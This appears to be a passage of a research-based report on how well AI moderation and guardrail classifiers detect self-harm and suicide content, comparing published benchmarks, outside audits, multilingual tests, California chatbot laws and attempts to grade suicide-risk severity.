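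| ToxicChat, built by outside researchers | 0.626 | 0.588 |

Llama Guard had a large lead over OpenAI's system on Meta's data, but not on OpenAI's data. On ToxicChat, which neither company had labelled, both systems did much worse and the gap between them was small. Markov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022, when their model beat Perspective on OpenAI's test set but mostly lost to it on a dataset from Jigsaw, which they did not find surprising.

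Developers usually test a classifier against the same definitions they trained it on. Llama Guard's 2023 policy, unusually, counted any reply to a user who expressed an intent to self-harm as a violation if it lacked links to appropriate health resources, even if the reply was entirely supportive. OpenAI's definitions don't cover a supportive reply that lacks such links, so its API would not be expected to flag one.

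Training and test data often share a source and annotators as well. Meta's test prompts were a random quarter of the Anthropic dataset that also supplied the training prompts, so they shared its style and subjects. The same red team labelled both parts. The classifier could therefore learn how the team labelled borderline cases and score higher by doing the same. A chatbot's users will write differently from the people who produced Anthropic's dataset, and its developer may want those borderline cases labelled differently.

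Meta's and OpenAI's figures for self-harm can't be ranked against each other. Llama Guard's 0.842 on prompts is almost identical to the 0.841 that OpenAI reports for its current model, but the two scores are based on different definitions of self-harm, different texts and different proportions of positive examples.

### Systems with only an overall score

Many results for guardrail classifiers do not separate self-harm from other harms. *ShieldGemma* (2024), for example, presents a family of guardrails from Google whose own policy doesn't include self-harm as a category to predict directly. To test the models on OpenAI's public dataset, the developers gave them OpenAI's definitions one at a time and combined the answers into a single verdict, so the results don't show how well the models recognised self-harm.

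NVIDIA has measured categories separately but presents the results as heatmaps, coloured grids that compare the predicted category with the correct one. *AEGIS* (2024), which covers an earlier NVIDIA guardrail, and *Aegis2.0* both include a heatmap for OpenAI's dataset. For the *Aegis2.0* heatmap, NVIDIA matched OpenAI's self-harm label to its own "Suicide and Self Harm" category. It also counted "Needs Caution" as correct for texts that OpenAI had labelled safe, which favours the classifier because a harmless message about death can receive that label without counting as an error.

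*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier from Fastino Labs and compares its overall F1 score with those of larger current guardrails. The table includes four of the competitors.

| System | Overall F1 on OpenAI's public test set | Average over five sets of prompts | Average over four sets of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.708 |
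| Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba | 0.688 | 0.887 | 0.841 |
| NemoGuard, from NVIDIA | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.759 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.805 | 0.696 | 0.665 |
| GLiGuard | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.827 |

Qwen3Guard has the best averages of the five models but the worst result on OpenAI's data, so the ranking can depend on the test set. None of these numbers shows whether a model detects self-harm better than it detects fraud or weapons. A guardrail could miss most self-harm messages and still have a high overall F1 if those messages made up a small part of the test.

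GLiGuard predicts 14 specific kinds of harm as well as an overall verdict. Its developers, Zaratiana and colleagues, used GPT-4.1 to write the category labels for the training data, and they describe this part of the training as weakly supervised. They also tested a rule that treats a prompt as unsafe if the model assigns it any harm category. The rule raised F1 from 0.934 to 0.977 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of unambiguously dangerous requests, but lowered it from 0.730 to 0.690 on OpenAI's dataset, which has more borderline texts. The developers want to make the model less sensitive to harmless trigger words, a weakness that could affect how it classifies messages about death.

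The next table lists the kinds of self-harm result that these sources provide.

| Source | System tested | Result for self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2026 sheet | OpenAI's current moderation model | AUPRC for three labels |
| Markov and colleagues | OpenAI's 2022 model | AUPRC for one label, on public and production texts |
| Inan and colleagues | Llama Guard, first version | AUPRC, precision and recall, for prompts and responses |
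| *AEGIS* and *Aegis2.0* | NVIDIA's guardrails | Heatmaps of predicted and correct categories |
| *ShieldGemma* | Google's guardrail | Only an overall score on OpenAI's dataset |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | GLiGuard and larger guardrails | Only an overall F1 in the main comparison |

### What an AUPRC leaves out

The quality of OpenAI's yes-or-no flags depends on the thresholds the company chose, and its sheet gives neither the thresholds nor the precision and recall they produce. Readers can't work out that precision and recall from the AUPRC of 0.841, because classifiers that behave very differently can have the same AUPRC.

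Suppose one classifier ranks 80% of the self-harm texts above every harmless text, but mixes the other 20% with so many harmless texts that its precision is 0.2 at any higher recall. Its AUPRC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84. A second classifier with a precision of 0.84 at every level of recall has the same AUPRC. If a developer wants to flag 95% of self-harm texts, four in five of the first classifier's flags will be false, compared with about one in six of the second's. At a recall of 80%, the first classifier is better because it raises no false alarms.

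Llama Guard had a higher AUPRC for self-harm in responses (0.943) than in prompts (0.842), but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed a quarter of the self-harm responses and only about an eighth of the self-harm prompts. The samples are small, but a developer who relied on AUPRC alone to decide where to use the classifier could have wrongly expected it to miss a smaller share of responses than of prompts.

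The difference was larger for OpenAI's API in the same study. Across all of Meta's categories, the API's AUPRC on prompts was 0.764. At a threshold of 0.5, its precision was 0.874 and its recall was 0.250, so it missed three quarters of the prompts that Meta considered unsafe. On self-harm prompts, the same threshold gave a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.800.

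## How well do general-purpose classifiers detect crisis messages in outside tests?

In tests by outside researchers, OpenAI's moderation model flagged about 68% to 88% of short messages about suicide or self-harm. Its recall was below 50% on broader, less direct or visual material, and below 10% in one test. However, some of these low figures do not measure missed crises. Verily Life Sciences, a health technology company, ran the most detailed test, which compared OpenAI's and NVIDIA's classifiers with its own filter.

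### The Verily study

Verily's filter is a language model with detailed instructions. It first decides whether a message shows a mental health crisis and then assigns one or more types of crisis. In October 2025, Nelson and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest and NVIDIA's NemoGuard on two sets of messages, using clinicians' labels as the right answers.

The first set contains 1,800 synthetic messages, half of which show a crisis. The crisis messages consist of 100 each for abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviours, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others, plus 100 that mix several types. The other half are routine messages to a health service about matters such as appointments, insurance, test results and diet. Many messages contain misspellings or texting abbreviations, and the median length is 12 words. About 91% of the crisis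 messages state the risk directly, as in "I want to kill myself".

The second set contains 794 messages, half of them crisis messages, from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset. Nelson and colleagues based their selection on the dataset's "Suicide and Self Harm" category, so these messages are closer to what a self-harm classifier covers than messages about neglect or psychosis.

| System | Recall, synthetic set | Specificity, synthetic set | Recall, Aegis set | Specificity, Aegis set |
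|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |

On the synthetic set, OpenAI's model missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages but flagged only one routine message. NVIDIA's model missed 217 crisis messages and flagged 220, or about a quarter, of the routine ones. Verily's filter missed nine crisis messages and flagged seven routine ones.

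The systems' results were much closer on the Aegis set. OpenAI's model missed 47 of 397 crisis messages and raised 40 false alarms. Verily's filter missed seven but raised 56 false alarms, the most of the three. The differences in specificity were not statistically significant.

### Results for self-harm and suicide

Nelson and colleagues also report results for each type of crisis in the synthetic set. OpenAI's and NVIDIA's categories don't match Verily's types, so the researchers checked only whether each system flagged a message at all. A message about suicide therefore counts as detected even if OpenAI's model flagged it only for violence. The recall of OpenAI's self-harm labels alone can't be higher than the figures below and may be lower.

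| Type of crisis | Messages | OpenAI recall | NVIDIA recall | Verily recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 131 | 0.702 | 0.840 | 0.939 |
| Suicide | 126 | 0.675 | 0.762 | 0.944 |
| Eating-disorder behaviours | 125 | 0.272 | 0.584 | 0.880 |
| Violence towards others | 119 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Psychosis | 130 | 0.208 | 0.685 | 0.962 |
| Neglect | 113 | 0.097 | 0.513 | 0.947 |

The message counts follow from the published recall and error counts. They exceed 100 because a mixed message counts under every type it contains.

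For self-harm, the paper gives OpenAI's system a precision of 0.243, which is the share of self-harm messages among all 378 messages that the system flagged for any reason. Of these, 92 were about self-harm, 285 were about other crises, and one was routine. The figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the system's self-harm flags were wrong, and the results don't give the precision of its self-harm label. Verily's figure of 0.953 for self-harm uses its filter's specific self-harm label, so the two figures aren't comparable.

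The paper also appears to have swapped the false positive and false negative columns in the OpenAI and NVIDIA rows of this breakdown. It lists 39 false positives and 286 false negatives for OpenAI on self-harm, but the system can't have missed 286 self-harm messages when there were only 131. A recall of 0.702 implies 39 misses, and the 286 are messages of other types that it flagged as self-harm. The recall figures are consistent with the columns being swapped, so they are still usable.

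The breakdown also explains much of OpenAI's low overall recall of 0.419. Of the 523 crisis messages its system missed, at most 80 involved self-harm or suicide. Another 91 involved disordered eating, which OpenAI's definition of self-harm includes. At least 352 misses, about two thirds, concerned only other crises, such as neglect and psychosis, many of which fall outside OpenAI's categories.

Even so, the system missed about three in ten of the self-harm and suicide messages, although most crisis messages in the set are explicit. The 95% confidence intervals for recall are 0.62 to 0.77 for self-harm and 0.59 to 0.75 for suicide. For disordered eating, the system found only 34 of 125 messages. Some of the misses may describe behaviour that Verily counts as a crisis and OpenAI doesn't, but the self-harm category may still cover eating disorders poorly, even though its definition mentions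 them.

### Limits of the Verily study

Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it, and Verily funded the study. Both clinicians who labelled the synthetic messages are among the eight. The team also appears to have used the synthetic set while developing the filter, which may have contributed to its recall of 0.990 on that set. The filter's specificity fell from 0.992 to 0.859 on the Aegis set, which Verily did not write.

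NVIDIA's model had a similar advantage on the Aegis set, because NVIDIA had trained it on some of those messages. Its recall was 0.907 on that set, while on Verily's messages it was 0.840 for self-harm and 0.762 for suicide.

The routine messages make the synthetic set an easy test of false alarms. A request to reschedule a blood test has little in common with a suicidal message, so OpenAI's specificity of 0.999 is almost no evidence of how the system would handle messages from a bereaved parent or a novelist. All the messages are also in English, with no earlier conversation. Nelson and colleagues warn that even the best system would raise many false alarms where crises are rare.

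### Clear-cut requests and medical questions

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) made a more independent comparison in *BELLS-O*, testing 33 systems, none of which they sell. They used 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, including self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, took others from existing datasets and generated the rest with a language model. They left out borderline cases, and two of the researchers approved every prompt.

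| System | Self-harm prompts detected |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 91% |
| Nemotron, from NVIDIA | 89% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 87.4% |
| Granite Guardian, from IBM | 81% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.2% |

With only 100 prompts, the top three are too close to rank. The 95% confidence interval for OpenAI's result is about 79% to 92%. Llama Guard 4's interval is about 54% to 73%, so it is probably worse at this task. That is consistent with its definition of self-harm, which is written for chatbots' responses.

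OpenAI's model may have had a small advantage, because some of the prompts came from the test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper. Most of the prompts are requests for harmful help. In one, the writer asks how much of a common medicine they would have to take never to wake up. The set therefore measures how well these systems detect dangerous requests, but not how well they detect messages from people who say they feel hopeless but don't ask for anything.

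OpenAI's model did much worse on medical questions. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries in ten equal categories, including one on lethal doses and one on euthanasia and suicide. About 40% of the queries are disguised as professional requests, for example by claiming that the information is for a toxicology report. OpenAI's model detected 46.0% of the dangerous queries and flagged 0.2% of 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam dataset. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model detected 98.6% and flagged 7.4% of the harmless questions.

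Li and colleagues don't report these detection rates by category, so OpenAI's recall on the suicide and overdose queries could be well above or below 46%. Other categories include covert poisoning and illegal organ harvesting, where the writer is a danger to someone else.

### Counselling transcripts

The lowest recall figures come from an audit of counselling conversations. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation systems on 258 transcripts from an existing research dataset. The dataset's creators had rated the counselling as high quality in 154 transcripts and low quality in 104. In the low-quality sessions, the counsellor mostly gave orders or potentially harmful advice.

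Kim and colleagues ran each system five times on every transcript and took the majority verdict. They report recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity, so readers can calculate specificity from the two reported figures.

| System | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.03 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
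| Llama Guard 3 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Flagging transcripts at random gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so none of the three did much better than chance. Llama Guard 3 had higher recall mainly because it flagged more transcripts of every kind. About 90% of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category for medical, legal and financial advice, which a counselling session naturally contains.

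The audit's 91% miss rate for OpenAI's model is a share of the cases labelled positive, not of suicidal clients. Kim and colleagues describe those labels in two ways. In their methods, they say that two of them labelled each transcript for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, following OpenAI's categories. When they report recall, however, they describe the positives as "toxic therapist responses", meaning harmful or inappropriate things a counsellor said. Under the second description, a dismissive remark to a grieving client could count as a positive even though it matches none of OpenAI's categories, and a client's disclosure of suicidal thoughts might not count if the counsellor responded well.

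The audit gives no separate result for self-harm. Its labels are also fairly uncertain, because both annotators labelled only 25 of the transcripts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, and divided the rest between them. The recall figures all match fractions of 35 (3/35, 1/35 and 12/35), so there may have been only 35 positive transcripts, or a small multiple of 35.

Kim and colleagues initially had the opposite worry, that moderation would interrupt therapy by flagging sensitive subjects clients need to discuss. OpenAI's model flagged only 2% of the material and ShieldGemma only 1%, so this rarely happened. The researchers also trained a small Mistral model to recognise harmful counselling. It reached a recall of 0.51, but its balanced accuracy of 0.58 implies that it wrongly flagged about a third of the acceptable material.

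### Generated images

OpenAI's published tests leave out images, and an October 2026 study helps fill that gap. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had a language model rewrite news captions as harmful prompts, including some that promote self-harm, and gave the prompts to five image generators. Eight annotators rated 1,500 of the images, with at least four ratings per image. The researchers counted an image as self-harm if its average rating was at least mild. Agreement on self-harm was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.80).

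They tested OpenAI's model, ShieldGemma and Amazon's Rekognition, an image-analysis service, at a threshold of 0.5.

| System | Precision, self-harm | Recall, self-harm | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.3% | 14.9% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Rekognition | 17.5% | 64.9% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| ShieldGemma | 9.4% | 58.5% | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Judging by the percentages, about 94 of the images showed self-harm. OpenAI's model flagged only 15 images, 14 of them correctly. Rekognition found about 61 of the 94 but raised nearly 290 false alarms, while ShieldGemma found about 55 and raised about 530 false alarms. Flagging images at random would give a precision of about 6%, so ShieldGemma's flags were only slightly better than chance.

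OpenAI's recall is low mostly because of the 0.5 threshold. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the model scores a random self-harm image higher than a random other image 95% of the time. Most self-harm images therefore scored higher than most other images, but still below 0.5. A lower threshold would catch many more of them but lose some precision. It would help much less with Rekognition or ShieldGemma, which rank the images poorly.

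The annotators judged what each image showed, so the test measures how well classifiers identify images that match the policy. None of the images came from a person in danger. Many of the generated scenes are bloody and unrealistic, and a photograph that a user takes of their own injuries might look quite different.

### Coded language

People sometimes write about suicide in slang or code, either because their friends do or because they want to avoid moderation. About 77 of the 900 crisis messages in Verily's synthetic set (8.6%) contain such language. Examples include "unalive" for suicide and "relief lines" for self-harm scars. Some of these messages are still explicit, since a writer can state a clear intention with a slang verb.

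Nelson and colleagues don't score the 77 coded messages separately. Verily's filter missed only nine crisis messages in total, so it found at least 68 of the coded ones. OpenAI's model missed 523 crisis messages, which could include all the coded messages or none of them.

*BELLS-O* includes disguised prompts, such as a question about a lethal dose with digits in place of some letters. Waibl and colleagues tested only dedicated attack detectors and general-purpose language models on these prompts, so the results don't show whether OpenAI's model or Llama Guard can detect them.

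Indirect wording is also hard to classify when it contains no slang. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compares classifiers on posts that annotators graded by suicide risk. OpenAI's moderation model had an F1 of 0.154 on the "ideation" grade, which includes passive wishes to be dead, while the moderation systems reached 0.71 to 0.73 on suicide attempts. Part of the difference arises because a system had to assign the right grade, not just detect the risk.

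Classifiers can also mistake figures of speech for self-harm. In Singapore, people express frustration by saying they want to "jump down MRT track", meaning in front of a train. Most of the guardrails tested in *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treat the phrase as severe self-harm.

### Languages other than English

Chua and colleagues, from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, built a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, a local form of English that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They used a language model to translate them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. To label the texts, they checked three language models' labels against those of six people fluent in Singlish, then took the models' majority vote on each text.

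The set separates self-harm into ideation (level 1) and action or suicide (level 2). OpenAI's model had an F1 of 0.468 for ideation in Chinese and 0.458 in Malay. For action or suicide, its F1 was 0.050 in Chinese and 0.157 in Malay, while Azure's was 0.549 and 0.483.

An F1 of 0.050 means that at least one of precision and recall was 5% or lower. The model may still have noticed the texts. None of OpenAI's three self-harm labels corresponds exactly to ideation or to action, so the researchers had to choose which label to match to each level. If the model recognised a text about suicide but gave it the label for the other level, the text would count as an error. Azure returns severity levels, which may have made the matching easier.

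Their overall results, which combine all harm categories, show how much a system's accuracy can vary between languages.

| System | Singlish F1 | Chinese F1 | Malay F1 | Tamil F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.665 | 0.006 | 0.185 | 0.006 |
| WildGuard | 0.789 | 0.688 | 0.390 | 0.023 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.605 | 0.542 | 0.659 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.833 |

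Amazon's service and WildGuard, an open research model, were both almost useless in Tamil, and Amazon's service was also almost useless in Chinese. OpenAI's model had an F1 of 0.682 in Chinese but averaged only 0.511 across the four languages.

Even the good scores are less impressive than they look, because about 77% of the texts are unsafe. A program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.87, above Qwen3Guard's average of 0.82. The set is also deliberately difficult, with about a fifth of it coming from an automated search for texts that five guardrails, including those of OpenAI, Azure and Amazon, would misclassify. These systems would probably do better on ordinary messages in the same languages. The Chinese, Malay and Tamil texts are translations, so they may not reflect how speakers of those languages write when in distress.

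### Why one system's results vary so much

The table collects the recall figures for OpenAI's model.

| Test | What counts as a positive | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, Aegis set | A message in crisis, mostly about suicide or self-harm | 0.88 |
| Waibl and colleagues | A clearly harmful self-harm prompt | 0.87 |
| Nelson and colleagues, synthetic set | A message about self-harm | 0.70 |
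| Nelson and colleagues, synthetic set | A message about suicide | 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues | A dangerous medical query | 0.46 |
| Nelson and colleagues, synthetic set | A message showing any of eight types of crisis | 0.42 |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | A generated image that shows self-harm | 0.15 |
| Kim and colleagues | A transcript with harmful content or a harmful counsellor's response | 0.09 |

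The results vary mostly because the tests count different things as positives. Recall is highest where the positives resemble OpenAI's own categories and lowest where they include things those categories don't cover, such as neglect or bad counselling. Low recall on such a test matters to a developer who wants to detect neglect, but it doesn't mean the self-harm label works badly. Changes to the model are unlikely to explain the variation, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced it since September 2024.

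The form of the text probably matters too. A short, direct message contains one clear thing to classify. A dangerous question in professional language may resemble the legitimate medical questions that the model has learned not to flag, and a harmful remark in a long transcript is a small part of the input.

The tests also use different outputs. Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's overall flag, while Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared self-harm scores with a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's thresholds may differ, so a developer who uses its flags could get different recall on the same images.

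ShieldGemma's results vary even more. It found 3% of the positives in the counselling transcripts, 59% of the self-harm images, and at least 95% of the medical queries. The last figure is inexact because the published count and percentage disagree. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items on a general benchmark of harmful text, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. The tests used different versions of ShieldGemma, so its results vary for more reasons than OpenAI's do.

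False-positive rates depend just as much on which harmless examples the researchers choose. OpenAI's model flagged 0.1% of Verily's routine health messages and 0.2% of the medical exam questions, but 10% of the harmless messages in the Aegis set. Nelson and colleagues took those messages from a part of the dataset about suicide and self-harm, so many probably mention the subject without showing a crisis.

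## Can a self-harm score tell how serious the risk is?

A self-harm score of 0.9 does not always mean greater danger than a score of 0.4. Someone who has already made a plan may write only that everything will be sorted out by Friday, which refers to suicide far less clearly than "I want to die." In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim tested whether scores from OpenAI's moderation model reflect the severity of risk. The scores separated more severe Reddit posts from less severe ones fairly well, but they were a poor guide to the exact level of risk and did much worse on short statements.

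### Why severity matters

People with suicidal thoughts need different help depending on how close they are to acting. For someone who wishes not to exist but has no plan, Krishnan and colleagues recommend direct engagement, a safety plan and scheduled follow-up. Someone who has considered a method or has access to one needs prompt evaluation and help putting the means out of reach. An application that treats both cases as emergencies could overload crisis services and lead to an involuntary psychiatric evaluation for someone with only passive thoughts, who might then avoid asking for help again. One that shows everyone the same helpline banner may do too little for a person with a plan.

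Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to help judge how serious the risk is. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a Nairobi study that used the scale, lists its five levels of ideation: a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent to act, and intent with a plan. A separate part of the scale records behaviour, including preparations, attempts and self-injury without suicidal intent.

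Kim, a psychiatrist, drew on the Columbia scale to define four levels for single posts, each with a matching response.

| Level | What the post contains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide or self-harm with no clear sign of risk to the author, such as concern for a friend | Make sure that resources are available |
| Ideation | A wish not to exist, hopelessness or serious distress, but no specific plan | Engagement, safety planning and follow-up |
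| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs such as a method, access to means or urgency | Prompt evaluation, help limiting access to means, possibly more intensive care |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a farewell or an immediate plan | Emergency psychiatric care |

The level names don't exactly match the Columbia scale's, where thinking about a method is still ideation. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, which validates a Korean questionnaire, puts people in the Columbia scale's high-risk group only if they reach its fourth step, intent to act. Krishnan and colleagues count both Behavior and Attempt as high severity, so their high-severity group starts lower. The Attempt level also covers past attempts, so a survivor who is now safe could receive the same label as someone saying goodbye. No level specifically describes people who currently injure themselves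 without wanting to die.

Severity grades in moderation products, such as Azure's, usually measure something other than how serious the risk is. *BingoGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation model with its own risk levels, reserves the highest self-harm grade for content that glorifies suicide or shows extreme acts. A calm statement of a suicide plan does not glorify suicide, so such a system could give it a low grade.

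Some products separate levels of risk to the user. Stamatis and colleagues told the language model that audits the chatbot Ash not to class passive ideation as an active crisis unless the user is also planning or preparing for suicide. Their instructions also exclude past self-injury that the user reports managing from this category, but include recent self-injury that is becoming more frequent or severe.

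Clinicians disagree about whether anyone should assign such levels. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. Someone labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never expressed, and someone labelled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress but still suffer harm in the mental health system. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A severity level can therefore help choose a response, but it can't predict what a particular person will do.

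### What California law requires

Krishnan and colleagues argue that regulation is making graded severity a legal requirement, and they cite the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. SB 243 requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It doesn't define those methods, mention severity levels or set a minimum accuracy, so Krishnan and colleagues read more into the law than its text contains, and a validated yes-or-no measure might be enough to comply.

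SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes other bots, such as those used only for customer service. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. The duty to refer is the same for a passive wish to be dead as for an immediate plan.

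From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they issued and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The law limits the report to a short list of items that does not include error rates. The Future of Privacy Forum warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that operators may have to monitor conversations and retain sensitive mental health information to comply.

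A newer law comes closer to requiring a judgement of severity, but only for children. The governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. From July 2027, an operator that identifies a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that could seriously endanger the child), give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline, or do both. The law's list of definitions does not include the quoted phrase, and the rule on evidence-based methods is unchanged.

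### How the researchers turned scores into levels

Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 English posts by hand from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, during one week in May 2026. Kim labelled every post, placing 127 at Indicator, 54 at Ideation, 123 at Behavior and 212 at Attempt. These proportions don't show how common each level is on the forum, because the team favoured posts that seemed to belong to less common levels.

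To check Kim's written criteria, the team had three psychiatrists, two of them colleagues from his hospital department, independently label 20 randomly chosen posts. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. A sample that size would contain about two Ideation posts on average, so the check provides little evidence about that level, which proved the hardest to recognise. Kim alone labelled the other 496 posts.

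OpenAI's model doesn't return severity levels, so the researchers derived them from its scores in two ways:

- In the fixed version, they took the higher of the scores for self-harm and self-harm/intent. A score below 0.10 meant Indicator, 0.10 to 0.35 meant Ideation, 0.35 to 0.70 meant Behavior, and anything higher meant Attempt.
- In the weighted version, they added 50% of the self-harm score, 35% of the intent score and 15% of the instructions score, then applied new cut-offs to the total.

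For example, a post with scores of 0.6 for self-harm, 0.8 for intent and 0 for instructions would count as Attempt in the fixed version. Its weighted total would be 0.58.

The researchers compared these results with those of several language models that received instructions written by Kim. The instructions define each level in one line and give four short examples. In two of these, a wish to die without a plan is labeled Ideation, and a question about a suicidal friend is labeled Indicator. Each model had to answer with a single letter.

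### Results on the Reddit posts

The table below uses three measures. High-severity F1 treats Behavior and Attempt as positive and the other two levels as negative. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the four levels, so Ideation counts as much as Attempt even though it has far fewer posts. Quadratic-weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises each error by the square of the number of levels it is off by, so an error of three levels counts nine times as much as an error of one.

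| Method | High-severity F1 | Macro F1 | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.565 | 0.238 | 0.000 |
| OpenAI, fixed | 0.850 | 0.377 | 0.567 |
| OpenAI, weighted | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.748 | 0.489 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.855 | 0.498 | 0.684 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.773 | 0.520 | 0.656 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.836 | 0.562 | 0.696 |

OpenAI's model had the best high-severity F1 of any system in the study, at 0.860, but a simple word-frequency model that the researchers trained on the same corpus scored 0.858. A program that called every post severe would score 0.787, because Kim labelled 335 of the 516 posts as Behavior or Attempt.

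OpenAI's scores do poorly at distinguishing all four severity levels. The weighted version rated 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. If an operator used that level to decide when to notify parents, it would treat at least 90 of the 304 less severe posts as the most urgent kind. Average scores rise with severity, but the ranges overlap so much, especially for Ideation and Behavior, that no set of cut-offs separates the levels cleanly.

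The next table gives the F1 for each level. The figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published macro F1 and the F1 scores for the other three levels.

| Level | OpenAI, weighted | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 0.415 | 0.786 |
| Ideation | 0.175 | 0.32* |
| Behavior | 0.28* | 0.467 |
| Attempt | 0.712 | 0.676 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's advantage in macro F1 is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for its score is 0.519 to 0.599, compared with 0.354 to 0.439 for the weighted version of OpenAI's scores. Much of the advantage comes from Indicator, the level for people who mention suicide but show no sign of being at risk themselves.

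Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about four in ten posts the wrong level. It was off by two or more levels on about 58 posts, compared with about 75 for OpenAI's weighted scores. A developer couldn't safely let either system choose between a helpline banner and an emergency response without human review.

Larger models and longer reasoning didn't help on these posts. Claude Fable 5 cost nearly seven times as much to run as Claude Haiku 4.5 and did slightly worse. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason step by step before answering, its macro F1 fell to 0.435. A majority vote among three models also did no better than Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. Labelled examples were more useful. Adding 32 of them to the instructions raised kappa from 0.698 to 0.769 on the 452 posts that hadn't been set aside as examples, although macro F1 hardly changed.

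### Results on short statements

Krishnan and colleagues then tested the systems on 405 single sentences written by a clinician. The 180 Indicator sentences are happy, neutral, sad or angry remarks that don't refer to suicide, such as "My shoes are tied." Another 90 are at the Ideation level, 90 at Behavior and 45 at Attempt.

The language models did much better on these sentences than on the Reddit posts, with kappa values from 0.80 to 0.90. GPT-5.5, which reasons before answering, had the highest kappa and a high-severity F1 of 0.932. The high-severity F1 of OpenAI's moderation scores fell to 0.430 in the fixed version and 0.403 in the weighted one, and kappa was about 0.4 in both.

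Krishnan and colleagues attribute the fall to the model rating low-risk sentences too highly, but their figures imply that it also rated severe sentences too low. A program that called all 405 sentences severe would find all 135 severe ones and have an F1 of 0.50, so a lower F1 is possible only if the system misses some severe sentences. The fixed version's F1 of 0.430 and four-level accuracy of 0.506 together imply that it rated at least 60 of the 135 severe sentences too low. For the weighted version, the minimum is 72.

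OpenAI's scores therefore don't consistently err on the side of caution. They overstated the severity of many long Reddit posts but understated that of many short, explicit sentences, which may be closer to what people send a chatbot.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The cut-offs may explain part of OpenAI's poor result. The researchers chose them from the distribution of scores for the same 516 Reddit posts instead of tuning them on separate data, and they acknowledge that better calibration could raise OpenAI's results. All seven measures in the study depend on the cut-offs, so it is unclear how well the scores alone would rank texts by severity. The study also tested only OpenAI's moderation service, although the researchers draw conclusions about such services in general.

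A more serious problem is that Kim wrote the definitions of the levels, labelled the posts, and wrote the instructions for the language models. Systems therefore score higher when they agree with Kim's judgement, and only the language models received his guidance. Krishnan and colleagues reply that he wrote the definitions and instructions before labelling any posts, and that they scored every system on the same posts. They concede that neither precaution removes the dependence on his judgement, and they want a second clinical team to write its own criteria and label the posts independently. The set of short statements doesn't solve the problem either, because a clinician both wrote and classified them.

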